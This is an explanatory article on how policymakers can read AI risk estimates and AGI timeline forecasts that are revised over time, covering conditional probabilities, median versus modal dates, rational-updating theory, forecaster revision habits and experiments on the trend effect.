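# How policymakers read AI risk estimates that change over time

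## What it means for an AI risk estimate to change

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a specified harm, usually by a given date. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, such as outperforming people at every kind of paid work. Survey teams, forecasting websites, think tanks and individual specialists publish both, and update them when their views change. When a source changes its published estimate of the same event, the change is a revision, and the successive values form a trajectory. The estimate that policymakers (elected or appointed officials and the advisers who brief them) see is therefore often the latest in a series. It is not yet known whether seeing the series informs them better than seeing the latest estimate alone. Almost no studies have directly tested how officials read sequences of AI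 forecasts, so most of the evidence comes from probability theory, experiments on other readers and other fields of risk.

### Probabilities and dates

An estimate of harm is a percentage for a particular event, sometimes with a deadline or a condition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents saw the question with no deadline, and others saw it with a limit of 100 years. In another question, about good and bad outcomes in general, respondents had to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist at some point. Without these details, a reader can't tell which question a quoted percentage answers.

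Whether a risk estimate is conditional on the machines' arrival matters most when forecasters change their expected arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that such machines arrive by 2040, and a 10% chance that they lead to a catastrophe if they arrive. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. If she raises the chance of arrival by 2040 to 80%, the chance of both rises to 8%. Her risk estimate has gone up by a third, though she thinks the machines are as dangerous as before. People in this field would say her timeline has become shorter, meaning that she expects the machines sooner.

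A date forecast is itself a squeezed-down set of probabilities. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, spreads her belief about some AI milestone like this:

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 (4% a year) | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 (1% a year) | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

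The forecaster's modal date, the single year she thinks most likely for the milestone, is 2028. Even so, she sees a 70% chance that 2028 ends without it. Her median date, by which she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened, is the middle of 2030. The median is later than the mode because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so some of her probability is spread over a long tail of later years.

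In real forecasts, the most likely year (the mode) can come before the median. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead writer of the AI 2027 scenario. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A reporter who compares an old mode with a new median can exaggerate a revision or report one that never happened. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, complained of this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

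A forecast date can also depend on a condition that readers may miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median date was 2050, assuming the panel does agree before 2100. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, and treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the chance of agreement doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s.

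### Why a published number moves

The simplest reason for an estimate to change is that the forecaster has learned something about the world. A new system finishes tasks that she expected to stay out of reach for two more years, a promising line of research stalls, or a government changes its policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that forecasts help to shape what they predict. If a government reads "20%" and imposes controls, and the forecaster then publishes 10%, the lower number does not show that the higher one was wrong. Some forecasters try to exclude this effect by making their estimates conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave their newest dates on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown.

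A new model or method can change an estimate even when nothing in the world has changed. Grace and her co-workers made small changes to their code and data cleaning between two editions of their survey, which moved one result from 2059 to 2060 using the same answers. One year hardly matters for a date that far away, but many dates come from models that project computing power, and Sarma and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as highly sensitive to their assumptions. Officials can learn something about the quality of the earlier estimate from this kind of revision. The danger has not changed, but officials who relied on the old figure still have to correct for it.

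Question wording affects estimates more than most readers would guess. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Both questions concern the same probability distribution, but the point at which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away in one version and 34 years away in the other. A survey team that switched versions between editions could report a 17-year change even if no respondent had changed their mind.

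In the harm questions, the median answer was 5% for AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% for human inability to control AI causing it. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but a newspaper that reported the first figure one year and the second the next would have said that the risk had doubled.

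Sometimes the same name refers to different milestones. HLMI has stood for "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and for "human-level machine intelligence", which in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) requires them only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Even definitions that look equivalent can produce very different answers. Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at all *tasks* by 2047, and the same chance that they would do so at all *occupations* by 2116. Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasters often treat as one: the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and the transformation of society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect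 on jobs until 2045 may both be right, but a minister who hears them a month apart may think that the forecast has moved from 2030 to 2045.

A group's average estimate can change solely because different people are forecasting, even if no individual has changed their mind, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) points out. *Thousands of AI Authors* drew its 2023 respondents from six publication venues, up from two in the previous edition, but found no notable effect on opinion. Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it compared two rounds of answers from 264 experts and skilled forecasters who had completed both.

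Finally, an estimate can change because time passes. If 2027 goes by with no milestone and no other news, the invented forecaster removes that year's 10% and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Her median moves from the middle of 2030 to the end of 2030. After an equally quiet 2028, it moves to the middle of 2033, three years later than where it started. The probability she gives to arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 55% to 50%, and then to 36%. She could have written out both revisions in advance as what she would publish if nothing happened. Non-arrival is evidence about the date, but it doesn't suggest that she misjudged anything.

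Estimates of risk over "the next ten years" can also change because the question covers a different period each time it is asked. Sarma and colleagues mention, based on admittedly thin data, that old AI predictions tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. A date predicted this way moves a year later every year, even if forecasters have learned nothing new.

One revision often has several of these causes, and a reader can separate them only if the forecaster does so first. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several reasons for a single shift, including a new version of a benchmark, results from newly tested systems, changed judgements about the model's inputs, and the passage of time.

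### One number, a range or a sequence

A briefing note for a minister could give the invented forecast as "2030", as "2030, with an 80% chance that the date falls between 2028 and 2050", or as "2034 in the first edition, 2031 in the second, 2030 now".

A date given on its own is easy to remember and repeat in a speech, but Ord objects that people do not hear it as a median. He says they take "four years" to mean three to five, and feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by the named year. The hypothetical forecaster gives a 45% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of 2030, so by her own estimate she is almost as likely as not to look wrong.

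A range fixes this problem but can make the forecast seem uninformative. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who understands such a distribution and replies that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "four years". In the discussion below his essay, one reader proposed giving three numbers (the 25%, 50% and 75% points), as American universities do with the test scores of the students they admit. Another replied that three numbers would only confuse most of his friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Nobody in the exchange offered a test of these intuitions about readers.

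A trajectory adds the direction and pace of change, and shows how often the source revises its estimates, by how much, and whether it tends to reverse earlier revisions. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to value the direction in particular. They rate the shift towards shorter timelines, which appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, as a highly robust signal, and specific dates as a weak one. The rating covers how consistent and independent the signals are, not whether the dates will prove accurate. Even the independence is open to doubt, since Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

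A series of medians can also mislead readers about uncertainty. A reader who sees 2034, 2031 and 2030 may take the four-year spread for the margin of error, though the interval around each date could be twenty years or more. Some revisions also barely change the median but do change how confident the forecasters are, which a list of dates would not show. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before but somewhat more confidence in them, because the forecasters' methods and evidence had improved.

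### Four tests of better communication

To say that one format communicates better than another is to say something about the policymaker who has read it. Four things are worth checking:

- The reader knows the current estimate, including the event and the deadline it belongs to.
- The reader grasps its uncertainty, and would not be astonished by an outcome that the forecaster considers quite possible.
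- The reader trusts the source as much as its record deserves, which may be less than before or more.
- The reader acts in proportion.

It is hard to test whether a source of AI forecasts deserves trust, because nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI against the outcome. The source has to be judged on shorter-term questions, such as how well it predicted the next year's systems, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

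A reader acts in proportion to an estimate if a different estimate would have led them to a suitably different response. They don't have to do what the forecaster would like, and two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation differently. Ord gives an example of failing to act in proportion, in which a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also find that outcome credible.

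Analysts disagree about how much response a given revision warrants. The RAND team thinks it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. Ord divides the same years by American presidential terms and finds very different scenarios. Both can be right, because building up a government's technical staff takes years under either date, while a bill that needs a particular president's signature has to pass before that president leaves office.

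The tests can conflict. A minister who understands that the range is wide may still pick the date in it that suits them, as Ord expects many ministers to do, so an estimate can pass the test on uncertainty and fail the one on action. A vivid early date may prompt preparation now, then make readers trust the source less than they should when the year passes quietly. Ord's commenters disagreed on this point. Some wanted forecasters to name later years to protect their credibility, while others thought it right to warn of a grave danger that could come early, even if the probability was below one half. A full trajectory lets readers judge the record, but the old numbers may distract them from the current one. An adviser preparing a single decision might accept some loss of trust for the sake of action, but an agency that publishes every quarter can't.

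### Three ways to read two estimates

Suppose a source put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 10% last year and at 20% this year. A policymaker can believe the latest figure, 20%, or average the two and believe 15%. They can also assume the estimate will rise by the same amount again, expect 30% next year, and perhaps start acting on 30% now.

Each of the three readings makes sense if the estimate changed for a particular reason. Keeping the latest estimate is reasonable when the forecaster added new evidence to last year's or corrected a mistake. Averaging is reasonable when both estimates are noisy measurements of an opinion that has not changed, such as surveys of two small samples of researchers. None of the three works if the wording or the milestone changed in between, because the two numbers then describe different things.

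Projecting makes sense if the source revises too little on new evidence, because its later revisions will then tend to go the same way. Done mechanically, it soon produces impossible estimates, since a move from 60% to 85% would project to 110%. Yet many readers naturally expect a forecaster who has revised once to revise again in the same direction, a tendency psychologists call the trend effect. Even people who know the objection to projecting do it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* grants that someone who reasons by the rules of probability should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, but then treats the run of other people's revisions as a reason to revise now.

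## What past revisions should tell a rational reader

If a forecaster weighed all her evidence properly when she moved from 10% to 20%, a reader has no reason to expect the estimate to keep rising. He also has no reason to average the two estimates, because the 20% already accounts for whatever led her to 10%. Both points follow from probability theory, which also gives a measure of how much an estimate should move over its lifetime. Real forecasters depart somewhat from the theory, and some of their habits justify a little extrapolation.

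### The next estimate should average out to the present one

Call the event X, perhaps a particular AI catastrophe before 2040. The forecaster's probability today is the probability of X given everything she knows today. Next month she will know all of that plus some news, and she will have a new probability. The law of iterated expectations fixes what she should now expect that new probability to be:

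E[next probability | today's knowledge] = E[P(X | next month's knowledge) | today's knowledge] = P(X | today's knowledge) = today's probability

Here E means the average over everything she might learn, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The law is the second equals sign. If 350 of 1,000 equally likely futures contain the catastrophe, her estimate is 35%. She will learn from next month's news which group of futures she is in. However the news divides the futures, the groups still contain 350 catastrophes in total, so their average rate, weighted by group size, is still 35%. This is the martingale property, which means that a rational forecaster's next probability should, on average, equal the present one.

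Suppose that today's estimate is 35% and the next can only be 50% or 20%, and let q be the chance of 50%. Then q × 50 + (1 − q) × 20 = 35, which gives q = ½. In the count, each group holds 500 futures, with 250 catastrophes in one and 100 in the other. Last month's estimate doesn't enter the calculation, so the two possible reports are equally likely whether it was 25% or 60%. A reader who thinks 50% is twice as likely as 20% because the estimate has been rising in effect holds a probability of 40% today, and so disagrees with the forecaster's present estimate.

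A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, although people often shorten the rule to say that she can't. Suppose her estimate is now 35% and her next one will be either 38% or 5%. The chance of 38% must be 10 in 11 for the average to stay at 35%. She can therefore be fairly sure that she will revise upwards, but only by 3 points, while the unlikely downward revision would be 30 points.

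The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning is 12.5%. If he avoids gaffes it goes to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Someone who saw only this winning path might accuse the observer of updating too slowly, since the estimate doubled three times in a row. But each doubling came with an equal chance of a drop to zero. (The impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4 also climbed for some weeks before it collapsed, for a similar reason.)

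### How much an estimate should move

The martingale property alone can't separate a steady forecaster from an erratic one, because large swings up and down can also average out to zero. Augenblick and Rabin therefore look at the size of revisions. They square each one and call the sum "movement", so a revision from 20% to 30% contributes 0.1², or 0.01. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero once the forecaster knows the answer. Their central result is that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

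The proof uses p for the present probability and r for the next one, whose average is p. The expected squared revision, E[(r − p)²], and the expected reduction in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − E[r(1 − r)], both equal E[r²] − p². Adding up the steps extends this equality to any number of revisions. No uncertainty remains once the event has happened or failed to happen, so the expected movement from now until then is p(1 − p).

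For an estimate that starts at 20%, the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose a forecaster hears nothing until the outcome. She has a one-in-five chance of a jump from 20% to 100%, a movement of 0.64, and a four-in-five chance of a drop to zero, a movement of 0.04. The weighted average is 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16. If the news arrives in pieces, movement differs between individual paths, but the average is the same. Augenblick and Rabin show this with the chance of throwing two heads with two coins, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

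A reader can use this to judge roughly how much an estimate should move. Suppose a forecaster's estimate goes from 20% to 40% and back. The squared changes add up to 0.08, half the total we would expect over the estimate's whole life, yet she is exactly as uncertain as when she started. After a second round trip the total reaches the full 0.16, and a reader should start to wonder whether she is reacting to noise.

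He shouldn't yet conclude that her forecasts move too much to be rational, though. The same paper gives a formula for how much movement would be surprising in a single series. If a rational forecaster starts at 20%, her movement will exceed about 2.18 at most one time in twenty. Each 20-point swing adds 0.04, so reaching that level takes 55 swings, or nearly 14 years for a source that publishes quarterly. The formula is cautious, and the real cut-off is probably much lower, but no AI forecast with half a dozen published revisions will come near it. A single series can't show that a forecaster moves too little, either. If the politician has a very small chance of a gaffe every day for a year and wins by avoiding one, a rational forecast rises in hundreds of tiny steps, with almost no movement in total.

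The test becomes useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. The excess was also a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much across some 286,000 sporting events.

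A forecaster can pass this test and still be badly wrong. If she ignores a whole line of evidence but treats the rest properly, her revisions will still be the right size on average. The test measures only whether her revisions are consistent with one another. Long-range AI forecasts have no outcomes yet, so this consistency is often all a reader can check.

### Why dates behave differently

Forecasters often publish AI timelines as median dates, which do not have the martingale property. If a forecaster thinks a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ. The median is the point where this falls to one half, which is about 6.6 years away (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). At the end of 2026, her median date is the middle of 2033. If 2027 passes without the milestone, she still thinks the chance is 10% each year, so her median date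 moves to the middle of 2034.

Her probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2035 goes down over the same period, because fewer years remain:

| End of year, no milestone yet | Median date | Years left | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2033 | 9 | 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% |
| 2027 | mid-2034 | 8 | 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% |
| 2028 | mid-2035 | 7 | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |
| 2029 | mid-2036 | 6 | 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% |
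| 2030 | mid-2037 | 5 | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% |

The forecaster broke no rule by revising her estimate in the same direction four times in four years, though a newspaper could describe this as a retreat. At the end of 2026, she saw a 10% chance that her estimate a year later would be 100%, because the milestone had arrived, and a 90% chance that it would be 57%. The weighted average is 10 + 51.3, or 61.3%, which is the estimate she published.

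Her mean date balances in the same way. Counting in whole years, she expects the milestone in the tenth year on average. A quiet first year, with probability 0.9, moves that date one year later, and an arrival in the first year, with probability 0.1, moves it nine years earlier, so the expected change is zero. Her median date doesn't balance, because a quiet year also moves it one year later but an arrival moves it only about six years earlier. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore expect her median date to move later, by roughly a third of a year on average.

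An unchanged date can therefore reflect a changed forecast. If this forecaster still says the middle of 2033 after a quiet 2027, her median is 5.6 years away rather than 6.6, and her yearly chance of arrival must have risen from 10% to 11.7%. She has become more confident of an early arrival. Similarly, a median date that moves earlier after a quiet year reflects more new evidence, or a bigger change of method, than the difference in dates suggests. Readers should compare the new date with the one the previous edition implied would follow a quiet year, but few publishers provide it.

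It is also much harder to tell when a forecast date has moved too much than when a probability has. A probability can only lie between 0 and 1, and the movement formula depends on those limits. For quantities without such limits, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for a rational forecaster under some circumstances. The reader therefore needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the start. If her standard deviation was ten years, the squared revisions of her mean date should add up to 100 on average by the time the milestone arrives. Eleven revisions of three years each would add up to 99. A forecaster who allows that the milestone may never arrive has no mean date, so this check is often unavailable. Officials who want to follow a forecast over time would do better to ask for the probability that the milestone arrives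 by a fixed deadline.

Readers can expect institutions' growth forecasts for a particular calendar year to become more certain over time, because less of the year remains unknown. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, estimate from German data that a growth forecast made in mid-September has an 80% interval of about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 points for the next. They complain that institutions usually publish such forecasts without any interval. Forecasts of when AI will arrive have no fixed end date, so they don't necessarily become more certain as time passes. A forecaster who gives AI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year will be as unsure how much longer she has to wait after ten years without it as she was at the start.

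### When extrapolation is justified

So far the forecaster has been rational, but if she tends to revise too little, it makes sense to project her revisions forward. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) proposed testing whether forecast revisions are correlated with earlier revisions. He called forecasts weakly efficient if they are not. A positive correlation suggests under-reaction, because revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative one suggests over-reaction, because they tend to reverse. Of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 showed a positive correlation.

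That result supports the habit of projecting, but a positive correlation rarely justifies projecting in a straight line. Suppose a forecaster's record shows that each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, a fifth as large. After she moves from 10% to 20%, a reader should expect her next estimate to be 22% and her later ones to level off near 22.5%. A straight line would put the next estimate at 30%. The reader also needs more than three or four published revisions to estimate that fraction.

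Later work found that average forecasts tend to be revised too little and individual forecasts too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions of average forecasts with the errors that remained afterwards, and found signs of under-reaction in the United States and other countries. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, made the comparison for both average and individual forecasts, using a survey of professional forecasts of American inflation from 1970 to 2020. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to come in another 1.1 points above the new forecast, so the average should have risen about twice as far. When an individual forecaster's estimate rose by one point, inflation tended to come in 0.2 points below the new forecast, so a rise of 0.8 points would have been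 enough.

A group's average forecast can move too little even when each member revises too much. Imagine 100 forecasters who all start at 20%, when their combined evidence warrants 40%. Each has seen only one noisy piece of that evidence. One piece points to 30%, another to 50%, and each forecaster sensibly moves only halfway towards the figure her own piece suggests. Averaging their answers cancels out the noise, but everyone has still moved only halfway, so the group lands on 30%. Its later revisions will then tend to be upward as the evidence spreads. If the forecasters trust their own pieces somewhat too much, as Broer and Kohlhas think they do, each will move further than her own evidence justifies, while the average still falls short of 40%.

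For AI forecasts, this suggests that a shift in the average of a survey of many researchers may be too small, while a shift in a single team's estimate may be slightly too large. The exact figures should not carry much weight, because forecasters of distant AI milestones can't check their forecasts every year and correct their habits, as inflation forecasters can. The average also under-reacted much less in some of the other data Broer and Kohlhas examined, such as forecasts of consumer prices, where the under-reaction was too small to distinguish from zero. Even in their main sample, average revisions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in later errors, and individual revisions for about 2%.

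What a revision implies also depends on the strength of the evidence behind it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler report that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters share this tendency, a small revision after a product launch is likely to be partly reversed, and a revision after a very surprising result may be followed by more in the same direction.

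Some forecasters also hold back revisions they have already made in their heads. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) followed about 100 professional forecasters a year who predicted current-year American inflation on Bloomberg's terminals. New inflation figures came out every month, but the forecasters changed their predictions only about five times a year, and by a fairly large amount when they did. The longer a forecast had stood, the less likely the forecaster was to change it in the next month.

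Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which forecasters reason perfectly but face a fixed cost whenever they change a published number, and also dislike standing far from the consensus. They fail the standard efficiency tests because their published numbers don't always match their beliefs. The cost could be the work of preparing an update or the embarrassment of seeming inconsistent, and both are easy to imagine at a think tank. An AI forecaster who has published nothing for eight months may have changed her mind several times since, and a sudden jump in her estimate may reflect eight months of evidence. A reader who expects a similar jump every month will be badly wrong. In the Bloomberg data, successive changes had a slight negative correlation, so projecting them forward would have made the forecasts a little worse.

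Infrequent publication does no harm by itself. If a forecaster gives her honest current probability once a quarter, the martingale property and the movement formula still hold for the quarterly series. They can fail if she publishes an old number as if it were current.

### Small steps and accuracy

The most direct evidence on which revising habits accompany accurate forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants who answered questions about world politics and could change their estimates at any time. They measured each person's habits on half the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question could not create a link between the two.

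Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, while those who made rare, large ones were about half a standard deviation less accurate. The typical participant made two forecasts per question, including the first, and revised by 20 percentage points at a time. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers picked from the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, though this result was less robust.

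Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first estimates, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. Telling a poor forecaster to make smaller revisions would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller or larger and found that the actual sizes were close to the best possible on average, though revisions 20% to 30% larger would have helped very slightly.

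This seems to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding of 20% too much movement, which came from the same tournament's data. The samples may explain part of the difference, since theirs included thousands of casual participants, while the 515 had all revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The measures also differ. A forecaster whose estimates swing back and forth before settling on a sensible final one shows excess movement, but the recalculation scored only her last forecast.

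Revision habits can be taught to some extent. Before each season, the organisers gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in probability and forecasting. The researchers reported in Scientific American that the trained group later revised in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate than the control group.

Atanasov and colleagues suggest using these patterns to identify good forecasters when no track record exists yet, for example on disruptive technologies, where answers come late. The patterns are useful but predict accuracy less well than a track record does. The correlation between the size of people's revisions and their accuracy on other questions was 0.45, compared with 0.75 for their past accuracy. Half the questions also closed within about three months, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for forecasts that run for decades. Forecasters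 who learn that readers admire small steps can also fake them by releasing a large change of mind in instalments, which Nordhaus's test would show as a positive correlation between their revisions.

### What the trajectory adds to the latest number

If a forecaster were ideal, her old estimates would add nothing to her latest one for predicting the event. Since real forecasters are not ideal, a reader can use a forecaster's old estimates to see how often she revises, whether she tends to reverse herself, and whether she moves her dates when nothing has happened. He will learn more from her revisions on twenty short-term questions than from four revisions of one distant date, because revising too much is a stable trait that shows up across topics.

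The trajectory also shows how quickly an estimate changes. A forecaster at 20% should expect a total movement of 0.16 before the outcome, but that movement can happen quickly or slowly. One estimate of 20% may have ranged between 5% and 45% in the past year, while another has stayed within a point of 20% for five years. Both forecasters could be rational if evidence arrives quickly in one field and slowly in the other. The difference matters to an official who must decide whether to sign a ten-year contract now or wait three months, because waiting is worth more when the estimate is likely to be much better informed by then.

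Bias is the hardest thing to detect from a forecaster's past revisions. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight by chance, and the examples of the politician and the receding median date show that longer runs can be rational. Many readers see one revision and expect another in the same direction, but to justify that they would need a long record, or revisions that mostly go the same way across many of the forecaster's questions. Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because people who follow AI read the same news and often revise together.

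## Experiments on expecting a revised estimate to keep moving

Psychologists test for the trend effect by showing people two successive forecasts of the same event and asking them to guess the third. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, named the effect and looked for it in five studies about climate change, landslides and earthquakes. Other researchers have asked whether a revision also changes how near an event feels and what people do about it. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers and passers-by. None of the experiments set out to test officials or used forecasts about AI. Ministers with specialist advisers may read two estimates more carefully than these participants did.

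### Guessing the third forecast

In Hohle and Teigen's first study, 62 students in Oslo read about an invented climate scientist. In 2000 she had put the chance that the world would be about 3 °C warmer by 2100 at either 60% or 80%, and in 2013 she put it at 70%. The students then wrote down the figure they would expect in another report from her ten years later. Although the current estimate was 70% for both groups, those who had seen it rise from 60% expected 75.4% on average, and those who had seen it fall from 80% expected 62.2%.

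The students also tended to expect a revised quantity to keep moving in the same direction. When Knutsen had raised her prediction of sea-level rise by 2100 from 20 to 40 centimetres, their average guess for her next report was 50.1 centimetres. When she had lowered it from 60 to 40, their average guess was 36.9. Readers may well expect a median date for advanced AI to keep moving too, though these studies didn't ask about dates.

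In the second study, Hohle and Teigen told some of their 243 American volunteers that a scientist had made the temperature forecasts, and others that a computer model had. For the third, they gave 101 students in Lillehammer a subject where climate change could plausibly help or harm, the size of Norwegian grain harvests in 2100. About half of these students saw the probability that fields would yield at least 500 kilograms per 1,000 square metres. The results for all the revised probabilities were:

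| Forecaster | Revision | Average guess for the next forecast | Expected a further move the same way | Expected no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist (Study 1) | 60% to 70% | 75.4% | 78% | 7% |
| Scientist (Study 1) | 80% to 70% | 62.2% | 66% | 22% |
| Scientist (Study 2) | 60% to 70% | 76.7% | 83% | 5% |
| Scientist (Study 2) | 80% to 70% | 63.8% | 65% | 13% |
| Computer (Study 2) | 60% to 70% | 69.2% | 63% | 11% |
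| Computer (Study 2) | 80% to 70% | 59.5% | 74% | 10% |
| Grain expert (Study 3) | 50% to 60% | 65.3% | 73% | 9% |
| Grain expert (Study 3) | 70% to 60% | 48.3% | 88% | 4% |

With one exception, the average guess went further in the same direction as the revision, by between half and slightly more than the revision's full size. The most common answer in every condition was a straight-line projection, so people who saw 60% and then 70% most often wrote 80%. The averages are smaller because other participants projected less or expected a reversal.

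The exception is the computer's upward revision, where the average guess fell just below the current 70%. Most people in that group still expected a rise, but a few gave very low probabilities. Hohle and Teigen suspect that these participants thought "about 3 °C", which they also saw written as 5.4 °F, was too exact a figure for a computer to rate as likely again ten years later.

Hohle and Teigen report that when a numerical forecast had changed, between 2% and 22% of participants kept the latest figure as their best guess. This range excludes the fourth study, which had no "no change" option, and a city in the fifth study whose estimate had stayed at 40%. Most participants expected that city's next estimate to be 40% again.

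Expecting a revised estimate to keep moving this strongly would have been about right for the average inflation forecasts that Broer and Kohlhas studied, but not for the individual ones. Hohle and Teigen's participants were guessing about one scientist or one computer model, so the individual forecasts are the closer comparison.

People also more readily expected the next revision to go in a direction that fitted what they already believed. In the first study, students who were surer that humans are changing the climate expected higher probabilities of warming in the next report, whichever way Knutsen had revised (correlations of 0.48 after an upward revision and 0.36 after a downward one). When she lowered her sea-level prediction from 60 to 40 centimetres, 35% of the students expected her to raise it again. If officials behave like this, one who already fears AI will more readily expect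 an upward revision to continue than a sceptical colleague will, and may treat a downward one as temporary.

### Worry and the level of risk

Hohle and Teigen's last two studies looked at worry, which the trend influenced less than it influenced expectations about the next estimate. An official could expect the next estimate to be higher without being more worried today.

In the fourth study, 78 Norwegian students read about three mountains that geologists rated for landslide risk as green, yellow or red. All three were now yellow, but two weeks earlier one had been green, one yellow and one red. The students ranked the people living below each mountain by how worried they would be, and 61% put those below the formerly green mountain first. Only 28% chose the formerly red one, although Hohle and Teigen point out that its record is arguably more sinister. The students had to rank the groups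 even if they saw no difference, and four wrote that there should be no difference.

The students then said where an actual landslide would surprise them most and least. They split almost evenly between the formerly green and the formerly red mountain, 48.6% to 51.4%. They thought the trend would frighten the residents, but the trend had no clear effect on how surprised they expected to be themselves.

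The fifth study set the direction of a revision against the level of risk. Its 210 American participants read about earthquake risk in three invented cities, on a scale from 0 to 100%. One group saw all three cities, and three other groups saw one city each. They rated how worried they would be as residents, from 1 to 7, and guessed the next estimate, due in two weeks:

| City | Two weeks ago | Today | Worry, all cities shown | Worry, one city shown | Next estimate, all shown | Next estimate, one shown |
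|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westerlea | 20% | 35% | 4.00 | 4.43 | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Pryedge | 40% | 40% | 4.48 | 4.25 | 40.0% | 36.6% |
| Brookland | 60% | 45% | 4.69 | 4.35 | 38.3% | 36.1% |

People who saw all the cities were least worried about Westerlea, where the risk was lowest. People who saw only one city were about equally worried at 35%, 40% and 45%. Without other cities for comparison, they had no way to tell whether 35% was a lot. The differences in worry were modest, at most 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but they suggest that an official who hears of a 10% AI risk could judge its size better by seeing estimates of other risks beside it.

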